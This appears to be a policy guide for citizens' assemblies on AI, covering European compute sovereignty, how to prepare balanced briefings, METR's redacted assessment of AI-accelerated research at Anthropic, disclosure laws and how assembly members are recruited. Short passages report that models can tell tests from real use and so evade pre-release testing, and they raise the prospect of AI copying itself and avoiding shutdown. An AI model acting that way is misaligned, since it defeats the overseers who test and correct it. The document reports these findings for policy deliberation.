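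Building 20 gigawatts of AI data centres would cost about $1 trillion, based on the 2025 industry figure, commonly put at about $50 billion per gigawatt, chips included. The EU's July 2026 tender for up to seven large AI centres aims for about €30 billion of public and private money, according to Brookings. At the same price, that would buy less than one gigawatt. A coalition that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to have 15 per cent of global AI computing capacity by 2030, as Stanciuc reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026). That target falls between the other two amounts. The coalition's plan, *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), states that no company, government or EU institution funded it and that industry experts had no veto.

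Comparisons of scale need checking before an assembly sees them. Belião contrasts Europe's JUPITER supercomputer, at 1 exaFLOP (a billion billion operations per second), with a single Google system at 42.5 exaFLOPs. But JUPITER's figure is for the 64-bit arithmetic used in science, while Google's is for much less precise 8-bit arithmetic. At 8-bit precision, JUPITER's roughly 24,000 chips are about as fast as the Google system. The gap in chip numbers is real, however. Europe's shared public supercomputers have about 57,000 AI chips between them, and Meta alone has aimed for 350,000.

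The summary of *Europe 2031* is dated 11 June 2026, the day before the US directive. The directive supported the essay's warning that access to American models is a favour rather than a right. It also weakened the case for one of the essay's remedies, negotiating guaranteed access with American providers. No contract with Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running, because the company had to obey the US government. Data centres in Europe would give European governments something to withhold in return, but only if they could agree to withhold it, and in the essay's story they fail to agree on retaliation.

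Kaltheuner (2026), in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, objects that the case *Europe 2031* makes for giving up climate goals and labour laws rests on uncertain assumptions. She adds that the essay dramatises the harm of ignoring a real danger but leaves out the harm of preparing for one that never comes. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects to the idea that Europe should accept almost any terms for access, including giving American cloud companies favours on energy and permits.

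Much of this dispute depends on open-weight models. As long as Chinese open-weight models stay only months behind the best American models, countries can fall back on them, and losing access to the frontier would be unpleasant but hardly ruinous for most public services. The essay assumes that the US and China will both ban open frontier models after the ransomware wave, which would remove this fallback. An assembly should hear evidence on how likely such a ban is. Members who favour strict limits on open weights for safety reasons should also know that these limits would make other countries more dependent on American companies.

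### What Apertus provides

Switzerland has tried a much cheaper approach. In September 2025, two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model that comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, under a licence that permits commercial use. They trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in more than a thousand languages, including Romansh and Swiss German.

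Apertus gives a country control over both the model's weights, which nobody can withdraw, and its training data, which outsiders can inspect. Few others have managed both. Switzerland also gained a team that knows how to train a large model. Public AI research, which a Swiss citizens' assembly has supported, can produce that expertise even if the model soon becomes obsolete.

Apertus still depends on other countries. The Swiss team trained it on thousands of Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, using software developed largely by American companies. Apertus performed well below the frontier models of its day. If the United States blocked chip exports, Switzerland could keep running Apertus but would struggle to train a much larger successor.

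Apertus also shows that two popular demands, for national public models and for a strict worldwide halt, can conflict. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the larger version, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is six times the ceiling in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. Under that treaty the Swiss could keep their model but could not train another of the same size, so people who make both demands would have to compromise on one.

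### One assistant, three designs

Suppose a ministry in a country of ten million people wants an AI assistant that answers questions about benefits, tax and permits. It could send each question to an American company's model. It could run an open-weight model on servers rented in an American cloud company's local data centre. Or it could run a model from the country's own universities on state-owned machines.

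| Who could… | Foreign service | Open-weight model on rented cloud | Domestic model on state machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| switch it off? | The company or the US government, within hours | The cloud company or the US government, but the ministry could restart it elsewhere | The country's own government |
| change it? | The company, by updating or retiring the model | The ministry | The ministry and the universities |
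| read its data? | The company, and US authorities with a legal order | The cloud company in some circumstances, and US authorities with a legal order | The state |
| raise its price? | The company | The cloud company, up to the cost of moving | Chip and electricity suppliers |

With the foreign service, the supplier controls the chips, data centres, software, weights and training data, while the ministry has its contract, its national law and a few staff. Even a supplier with good intentions may need to keep citizens' questions for a while. Anthropic, for example, requires customer data for Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse.

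Moving to an open-weight model gives the ministry the weights but does not change who controls most of the other layers. The ministry can take the model to another provider, unless it has built the assistant around tools that work on only one company's cloud. It also has to deal with the model's faults itself, since no developer will repair them overnight. Renting from a domestic cloud company would reduce the reach of American law, though that company's chips would still come from abroad.

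The third design removes the foreign off-switch, but an export ban could stop the ministry from replacing worn-out chips. The design also gives the state all the citizens' questions. Someone who asks whether a new partner affects her housing benefit may worry more about her own ministry seeing the question than about a company in California seeing it. AI sovereignty does not protect her from the ministry, so she needs democratic control, such as a data-protection office that can inspect the system and fine the ministry.

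A price increase is a small risk for an assistant like this. If each resident asks five questions a year and each answer costs half a cent, the foreign AI service costs $250,000 a year, and even a tenfold increase would raise that only to $2.5 million. State-owned machines might need 32 H100 chips, which would have cost about $1 million in 2025, and fifteen engineers at $120,000 each would add $1.8 million a year. For a single service, skilled people may therefore be a larger continuing expense than chips. Training a model the size of Apertus would take about six million chip-hours, or $12 million at $2 an hour, not counting failed attempts and salaries.

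The right design depends on what the assistant does. Belião would accept foreign dependencies for a chatbot that gives out public information, but would accept them for a system that decides who receives benefits only if the government had taken serious precautions. For the chatbot, the foreign service with a fallback is probably good enough. The ministry would keep an open-weight model ready on other machines and run the whole service on it for one day each year. Specialists can measure how many more mistakes the fallback makes than the foreign service. Citizens can then say how many extra mistakes they would accept, and for which tasks, to avoid sending their questions to a foreign service.

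### How the word "sovereign" misleads

A minister could call the second or third design "sovereign", and perhaps the first too, with the right contract. Stanford HAI notes that even "compute sovereignty" can refer to where a data centre is, who owns it or who supplied the chips. Companies often use "sovereign AI" to mean that a customer keeps control of its own data and models, which has little to do with national independence. Song and colleagues describe firms selling "sovereignty as a service", with local data centres and legal arrangements that can deepen dependence while appearing to reduce it. Tanner and colleagues report that in a 2024 partnership, the UAE's state-aligned company G42 kept ownership of the physical infrastructure and Microsoft got operational control.

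A minister might call an AI assistant "sovereign" because its data never leave the country, while her opponent says it isn't because its chips are American. A listener still wouldn't know whether a foreign government could switch the assistant off. The label can also lead governments to waste money. A government that fears a switch-off might pay for a data centre at home but run a foreign company's closed model there under licence, and the company could still withdraw the model.

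The word "sovereignty" can also hide a transfer of power within a country. Stanford HAI points out that authoritarian governments used earlier talk of digital sovereignty to justify censorship and surveillance.

Belli and Belião both suggest questions for testing such claims. Combined with the worked example, they give a list that a chair can put to anyone who calls a system sovereign:

1. Which layers does the country control, and who controls the others?
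2. Which foreign company, court or government could still switch the system off, change it, read its data or raise its price?
3. What will the system do, and which uses are off limits because the dependency is too risky?
4. If the main supplier withdrew tonight, what would still work tomorrow?
5. How long would it take to move to another supplier, and what would it cost?
6. Who outside the supplier can inspect the training data and later changes to the model?
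7. What is the public giving up in money, quality or electricity?
8. Who could stop the country's own government from misusing the system?

Speakers can easily answer the fourth question with reassurances, so the chair should ask when someone last switched off the supplier's service as a test, and what broke.

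## Preparing the evidence when experts disagree and facts are withheld

When a chair asks how long a public service could run without its main AI supplier, two specialists may give different answers, or an official may reply that the test results are confidential. Members can't resolve either problem during a session, so the organisers have to prepare for both in the briefing members read beforehand.

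### Making a balanced briefing

An editor with no stake in the outcome should write the briefing, and an advisory group whose members disagree with one another should check it. For an assembly on the pace of AI development, the group might include a researcher who wants a worldwide halt, a policy director from an AI company, a former official who worries about China, a trade unionist, and an academic who thinks people exaggerate the largest risks. Each camp should choose its own representative, because a sponsor making the choice can easily pick someone who only mildly opposes the sponsor's view.

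The group sorts the contents of the briefing into facts its members agree on and points they dispute. For example, on the claim that China is about to overtake the United States, they could probably agree that estimates of the American lead in late 2026 ranged from about four to nine months and covered only released models. They would not agree on whether the lead could survive a slowdown. For that question, the briefing should set out each answer, the best reason for it, and who holds it. "Experts disagree" is too vague, because a reader can't tell whether opinion is evenly split or one researcher disagrees with all the others.

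Each claim needs a source, a date and a note of who paid for the work. The date matters because a six-month-old statement about what AI can't do may already be wrong. Before printing, someone outside the group can pick twenty claims at random and check them against their sources. If two or three don't match, the editor should check the whole document.

Any company, agency or researcher that the briefing criticises should have the right to reply within perhaps ten days. The editor corrects real errors and prints any remaining objection next to the claim, at a fixed length, but the party replying can't veto the claim. Advisory members who disagree can sign a short dissent, but they shouldn't have a veto either, because the text would be reduced to statements that nobody objects to.

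The opposite mistake is to give two sides equal space when the evidence strongly favours one. The BBC told its journalists in 2018 that they didn't need a climate change denier to balance a report on climate science. An AI briefing should present competing views on values and forecasts, but not on facts that anyone can check. Organisers can tell that a briefing has failed if witnesses spend their time correcting it, or if one camp leaves the advisory group and explains why in public.

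### Standing scientific panels

An advisory group can't review all AI research itself, but it can start from the work of two international panels.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and governments and international bodies nominate an advisory panel. Its mandate is to summarise the science on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how to manage them, without recommending policies. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, which came out in February 2026. They warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testing before release could miss dangerous abilities. The United States declined to back that edition.

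The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them. It approved the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Each year, the panel must summarize existing research that is relevant to policy, without prescribing any policy. It presents the summary at a UN dialogue on AI governance, which was scheduled to hold its first session in Geneva in July 2026.

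Both mandates leave value judgements to others, which suits an assembly. The UN panel's rules on nationality may give it more credibility in countries that build no frontier models, while the International AI Safety Report has had more time to develop its methods. The report also handles disagreement well. Its first edition recorded that some experts find loss of control implausible, some find it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention, a range of views that a single average would have hidden.

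The main weakness of such panels is that they are slow. The February 2026 edition predates the summer's hacking incidents and most of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. An assembly meeting in December could use it for background, but would need newer evidence on both subjects.

### Expert surveys and forecasts

A survey shows how many experts hold each view. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent, while more than a third put it at 10 per cent or higher. But the answers depended heavily on wording. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation until 2116. The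 two questions are nearly equivalent, so a briefing that quoted only one date would mislead its readers.

Forecasting tournaments also test how accurate people's predictions are. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Participants also predicted whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3 per cent chance and the specialists 8.6 per cent, and it happened in July 2025. Although the specialists came closer, the institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on such short-term questions and their views on extinction,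 so an assembly can't use that accuracy to decide which forecast for 2100 is right.

### Joint work by opponents

Another option is to have opponents work on the question together, which Daniel Kahneman called "adversarial collaboration". The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The study brought together 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, which were questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the longer-term risk. By the end, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 per cent. An existential catastrophe here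 means extinction or a similarly drastic and lasting loss.

Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best cruxes was whether an evaluator such as METR would find strong evidence, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would on average close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. Ignorance of the other side's arguments didn't seem to explain the gap, and the two groups expected fairly similar things to happen by 2030. They differed more over the longer term, and over how much evidence anyone should need before believing that the world will change suddenly. They were much closer on the broader risk of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, which the sceptics put at 30 per cent and the worried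 group at 40 per cent.

Twenty-two people, chosen because they disagreed, can't represent all experts, and AI has changed greatly since 2023. The result still suggests that an assembly shouldn't wait for experts to agree before it decides. Eight weeks of paid discussion barely changed the participants' views, so a morning's panel session is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

Opponents can sometimes agree on what to do even if they disagree about what will happen. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and surpasses humans within a few years. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would change society over decades, much as electricity did. That November, people from both teams published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*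 in the magazine Asterisk.

They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that nobody had solved alignment, and that people should not yet let AI control critical systems. They also agreed that an AI able to do nearly everything humans can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They supported transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and wanted governments to be able to track what the industry was doing. They all thought a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself inside a company, would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

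A statement like this is very useful to an assembly because members can support outside audits without first deciding which forecast is right. Organisers can get a smaller version by asking two opposed witnesses to write one page together before the first session. The page would list what they agree on, where they disagree, and what finding would change each witness's mind.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

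Outsiders watching for an intelligence explosion need facts that only AI companies have. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 is the best example so far of how much outsiders can learn and how much of it they are allowed to share.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

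METR reported that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as in that earlier period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

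Readers can examine the calculation based on the index, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR relied on most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which would help show whether the acceleration can continue. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

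The assessment also showed how a company's public statement can be defensible and still leave the wrong impression. Anthropic stated in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, but it considered a figure above two plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

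Redactions don't mark everything a report leaves out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February report, found that the company had relied substantially on unpublished evidence, although the report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on. METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. Outside readers would have had trouble discovering this themselves.

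Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a verdict. Rival companies could then copy safety methods that work, and outside scientists, who have less to gain from faster development than company employees, could contribute. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, which Cotra thinks would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. This last benefit matters most to an assembly, because its members have to decide whose word to trust.

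### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic says it withholds some information about its safety work because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive. Both reasons may apply to a technique that speeds up AI research. If Anthropic published it, rivals would move faster, which supporters of pacing want to avoid, and Anthropic would lose an advantage. An outsider can't tell which concern led to a particular redaction.

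A British parliamentary committee tested the limits of these reasons when its chair, Liam Byrne, asked for the full METR report on 27 November. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, accepting the case against publication but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. His argument is strong, because harm from publication is no reason to refuse a confidential reading. Anthropic could reply that committees leak, and that parliamentary privilege protects an MP who reads a secret aloud in the Commons. A supervised reading room would reduce the risk of leaks, but not the risk of disclosure in the Commons.

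The case for secrecy is stronger when publication could help someone attack systems that people rely on. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publication carried little risk. It also let others check the work. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers the keys, but experts have to examine the subtler AES result. Green adds that the timing was good because the world is moving to new encryption standards, and people could have more confidence in any that survive such attacks (quoted in Willison, 2026).

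By December the findings were more sensitive. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had told the government about the weaknesses and restricted access to the details. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they did not announce a pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

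The usual compromise for software flaws is to tell the maker privately and publish after a fixed time, often 90 days. That may be too short for encryption, since banks and hospitals can take years to replace it. Keeping a flaw secret indefinitely is also dangerous. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for its own use, but it leaked in 2017, and attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. The agency both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so it has a conflict of interest over when to reveal a weakness.

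An assembly can set rules for such cases without knowing the details of an attack. It could say who may order secrecy, for how long, and who reviews the order. It could also ask companies to publish a digital fingerprint of each secret finding. This short code reveals nothing about the contents, but people can later use it to prove what the company knew and when.

### The independence of government testers

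A government testing body can see secret evidence and answer to the public for how it uses that evidence, provided that neither companies nor politicians control what it reports. In the United States, this body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department.

The independence of the US centre for AI safety looked doubtful in autumn 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, cites two unnamed former officials who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader, after one director lost the job within days in April and the next resigned after a few months. It had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The centre gets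 $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier reported, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

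Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, and both could be right. Neither story gives an example of anyone changing a result, but without published reports, outsiders couldn't tell if someone had. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash-test cars and publish the data.

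A tester also depends on companies giving it access to their models. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). On 3 December, a British minister told MPs that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). An assembly that heard only the minister might think that companies had to take part. Members can ask any government tester who can dismiss its head, who can delay a report, whether a company can refuse a test, and when it last published something that its own government disliked.

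### What disclosure laws require

American states have begun to require some disclosure. The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act* describes the New York law and compares it with the other two state laws. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the Illinois audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| State law | Takes effect | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
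| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents to the state within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to the other two, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

In a safety framework, a company explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. California also requires a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of the risk assessment and of any part outsiders played in it. An assembly can quote these documents and use them to compare a company's conduct with its promises.

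California's law leaves much of the evidence hidden from the public. Companies may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security from what they publish, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Incident reports and companies' summaries of risks from models they use only internally go to the state's emergency office, and the public can't demand copies. Companies also describe their own procedures, but these descriptions don't show that the procedures work. The law would not have required Anthropic to publish how fast its internal models were improving, so the evidence missing from METR's report would still be missing.

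Penalties are modest. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company the law covers. A company might rather pay that than disclose something embarrassing. METR has pointed out that wider disclosure duties may give developers a reason not to look for risks, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*.

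### Using evidence that stays private

According to PulseAugur's summary, METR proposes disclosing information in tiers. A company might share what it can't make public with a government, selected researchers or a trusted intermediary.

British courts have long dealt with withheld evidence. When the government relies on secret intelligence to deport someone, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the evidence and argues on that person's behalf. After seeing it, the advocate normally can't discuss the case with the person without permission, so the person can't say which parts are wrong. Reviewers who see secret evidence for an assembly would have the same difficulty consulting its members. Members should therefore give reviewers written questions before the reviewers see the file, because follow-up questions may be impossible afterwards.

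Two reviewers with opposed views would be better than one neutral reviewer. A supporter of pacing and a sceptic could both read the full METR report, then tell the members, on a single page, whether the withheld evidence supports the published conclusion and which of the members' questions it affects. Members would have good reason to believe an answer that both reviewers gave, because the two usually disagree. If the answers differed, members would at least know that the withheld evidence doesn't settle the matter.

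An assembly can't force a company to admit reviewers, but a legislature often can. Mowshowitz backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers, since employees are usually the first to know when a company breaks its own policy.

If members have to rely on a trusted third party's summary instead, the terms under which it was written matter as much as who wrote it. The author should at least be free to say, as METR was, that the company removed something and whether the conclusions depend on it. Members should also know who pays the author, a question that embedded evaluators raise too.

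Summaries should give their confidence in numbers, because one reader may take "likely" to mean 55 per cent and another 90. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, defines "likely" as at least 66 per cent. It also rates the quality of the evidence separately, because "50 per cent" can describe either a well-studied coin toss or ignorance. METR came close to this standard when it gave its range from 1.3 to 3 and called its 80 per cent estimate substantially uncertain. Brinsa adds that the METR team was not unanimous, which a summary should also mention.

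### When a gap should limit a conclusion

To test whether a gap in the evidence matters, members can consider what they would recommend if the mildest plausible answer were true, and then if the most alarming one were. If the recommendation is the same, the gap does little harm.

Members might consider a proposal that frontier companies report their progress to a public body every six months. If models are improving 1.3 times as fast as before, each report would cover about eight months of progress at the old pace, and if they are improving three times as fast, it would cover eighteen. Members may want regular reports in either case, so they can recommend them without seeing the redacted evidence, but the interval they would choose may depend on it. To limit each report to six months of progress at the old pace, companies would have to report about every four and a half months in the first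 case and every two months in the second. Members could recommend the two-month interval until someone they trust has seen the evidence, or let the public body adjust the interval.

Members should also ask who chose what to leave out. They should be more suspicious of an omission if the party responsible benefits from the conclusion, and less suspicious if a critic has read the missing pages and still agrees with it. But suspicion isn't evidence of what was withheld. A redacted page may contain something alarming, something reassuring or routine technical details such as computer settings, so members should not assume the best or the worst.

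Members should leave a claim out of their reasons if they can't say what they would conclude at either end of the range, or if all the evidence for it comes from one party and nobody has checked that evidence. They can still recommend a way to get the evidence and a temporary rule until it arrives. They might write: "We support a 60-day wait before companies use a new model for research. We have seen METR's estimate but not most of the evidence behind it. The wait should end after a year unless reviewers who have read that evidence tell Parliament it is still needed."

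## Running a citizens' assembly or a deliberative poll on AI

Once the briefing is ready, organisers need people to read it, question it and reach a judgement. Two recent citizens' assemblies show how this works for AI. In November 2025 the EPFL AI Center, part of a public university in Lausanne, brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for two weekends. In May and June 2026 the nonprofit Civic Genius ran an assembly over three weekends in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, on how the county government should use AI. An assembly on the pace of AI development would go through the same steps, although neither of these set out to decide limits on frontier AI.

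### Drawing members by lot

Random invitations stop organisers from picking people they know, but people can still decline. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives unusually full figures for each stage of recruitment. The Swiss Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, with a balance of ages and sexes. Of the people invited, 734 (about one in 10) filled in a questionnaire about AI, 177 (about one in 40) also said they were willing and able to attend all four days, and 40 (about one in 175) took part.

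The group's make-up changed along the way. Respondents placed themselves on a political scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right). The political shares below leave out those who didn't answer.

| | Replied (734) | Volunteered (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Left (0–3) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Centre (4–7) | 63.0% | 65.8% | 62.2% |
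| Right (8–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

Graduates were more willing than others to give up two weekends, and people on the right were less willing. The organisers corrected for this with a weighted draw, which gave volunteers from under-represented groups a better chance of selection. Graduates made up 87 of the 177 volunteers but only 15 of the 40 members. To get that mix by balancing education alone, the organisers would have had to give each graduate a 17 per cent chance of selection and each non-graduate a 28 per cent chance. They actually balanced age, sex, education and politics together, so the result was a compromise between several targets.

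The draw improved the group's balance most on education. Graduates made up a smaller share of the members than of the 734 replies, presumably because they had also been more likely to reply. The draw improved the political balance less. Only 11 volunteers placed themselves on the right, and three of them became members, when four would have matched the survey. The left's share moved slightly further from the survey figure. These are differences of one or two people, but in a group of 40 each person is 2.5 percentage points.

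The largest loss came before the draw, when nine people in ten didn't reply. The EPFL AI Center thinks the technical subject may have put off people who felt they didn't know enough about AI. A weighted draw can correct for this only if organisers measure the relevant trait and use it in the draw. The Swiss organisers had asked all 734 respondents how they felt about AI, and 37 per cent were positive, 30 per cent neutral and 31 per cent negative. They could have reserved about 15, 12 and 12 seats for these groups, but didn't use attitude to AI as a criterion. For a climate deliberation in 2026, South Korean organisers surveyed 10,000 people and then drew 312 members to reflect the range of stances on the climate crisis as well as gender, age and region, according to the Korean news site Bizhankook. An assembly on the pace of AI should do the same with attitudes to AI, because its critics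 will want to know how many sceptics and enthusiasts took part.

Organisers can also deliberately recruit a group that doesn't match the population. In September 2026 South Korea's presidential Committee for Basic Society recruited 200 people by random telephone dialling to discuss jobs, income and public services during the AI transition. Financial News' *How Will AI Change Jobs, Income and Welfare?* (2026) explains that half of them were aged 15 to 34, roughly twice that group's share of the population, because young people will live with the results for longest. The participants studied for ten days and then met for two. In October, 20 of them were to join 20 experts in drafting proposals for November. The extra young members are easy to defend, but the organisers would have to give each young member's answer less weight to estimate national opinion.

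### What forty people cannot show

Suppose 5 per cent of a population believes that hospitals should not use AI at all. If organisers draw 40 people at random, the chance that none of them holds this view is 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 13 per cent. In another 27 per cent of groups, exactly one member holds it and has to argue for it alone. Organisers would need 59 people to bring the chance of missing the view down to 5 per cent. Quotas help only if the view is correlated with a trait they cover.

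If nobody in an assembly objects, that is therefore weak evidence that nobody outside it does. Enlarging the group can address this but is expensive. It is cheaper to find out which minority views exist and invite people who hold them to speak as witnesses.

The margin of error on a vote also grows as the group shrinks, from about 10 percentage points with 100 people to about 15 with 40. If 24 of 40 members support a proposal, support in the whole population after the same discussion could be from 45 to 75 per cent.

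### Payment and attendance

Civic Genius recruited more widely than the Swiss. It posted 15,000 letters, using voter and tax records, and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. According to National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, it then used a selection tool called Panel to draw a representative group from the respondents.

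Members received $500 for about 40 hours, or $12.50 an hour, and Civic Genius provided childcare. Washington State's minimum wage is over $17 an hour, so the payment covers some expenses but won't replace the wages of someone who gives up weekend shifts. Organisers who want such people to attend should pay at least what they would lose and state the amount in the invitation, because people who can't afford to lose wages won't reply otherwise.

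Some accounts give the assembly's size as 40 and others as 29. According to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear From the Public*, Civic Genius selected 40 people, 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations. The selected group matched the county on paper, but it had lost more than a quarter of its members by the time it voted. That could make it less representative if, say, most of those who left were parents of small children. The Swiss organisers drew replacements for people who declined until they had 40. Organisers can also select a few reserves who attend the first day, and they should publish the make-up of both the group they invited and the group that votes.

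### Learning and questioning experts

Members spend the early sessions learning. In Switzerland, they first agreed on rules for their discussions, including balanced speaking time. Marcel Salathé, a professor at EPFL, then explained how AI works and what it takes to develop it, and two members of the national parliament spoke about regulation, data security and digital sovereignty. On the second day, members heard from Salathé again and from Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++. Small groups then noted what they had learned and began to identify issues.

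The Snohomish members heard from university researchers, law professors, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from anyone in the county government, whose use of AI they were supposed to guide. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, several members asked why. Nate Nehring, a county councilmember who had sponsored the assembly, said he had recommended sending IT staff. The county executive's office said it had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence.

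Excluding officials was reasonable, since those who already use a system may defend it. But members were surprised to learn from a list how many AI tools the county already had, including one that helps emergency call operators decide what to ask. They later argued over whether the county should drop a system if its error rate exceeded 15 per cent or 5 per cent. Someone who ran these systems might have known how often they went wrong, and without that figure it is hard to know whether either limit would change anything. Officials could have answered questions in an open session and then left the room, which would have protected the members' independence just as well.

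The sharpest dispute was about the environment. Jessica Rhodes, a member who works at an elementary school, told KNKX that the facilitators were "very dismissive" of environmental concerns and kept steering people back to the topic. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, replied that they had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county controls directly. Rhodes and a few others then wrote their own environmental recommendations outside the sessions, and after some argument the facilitators agreed to append them to the final report.

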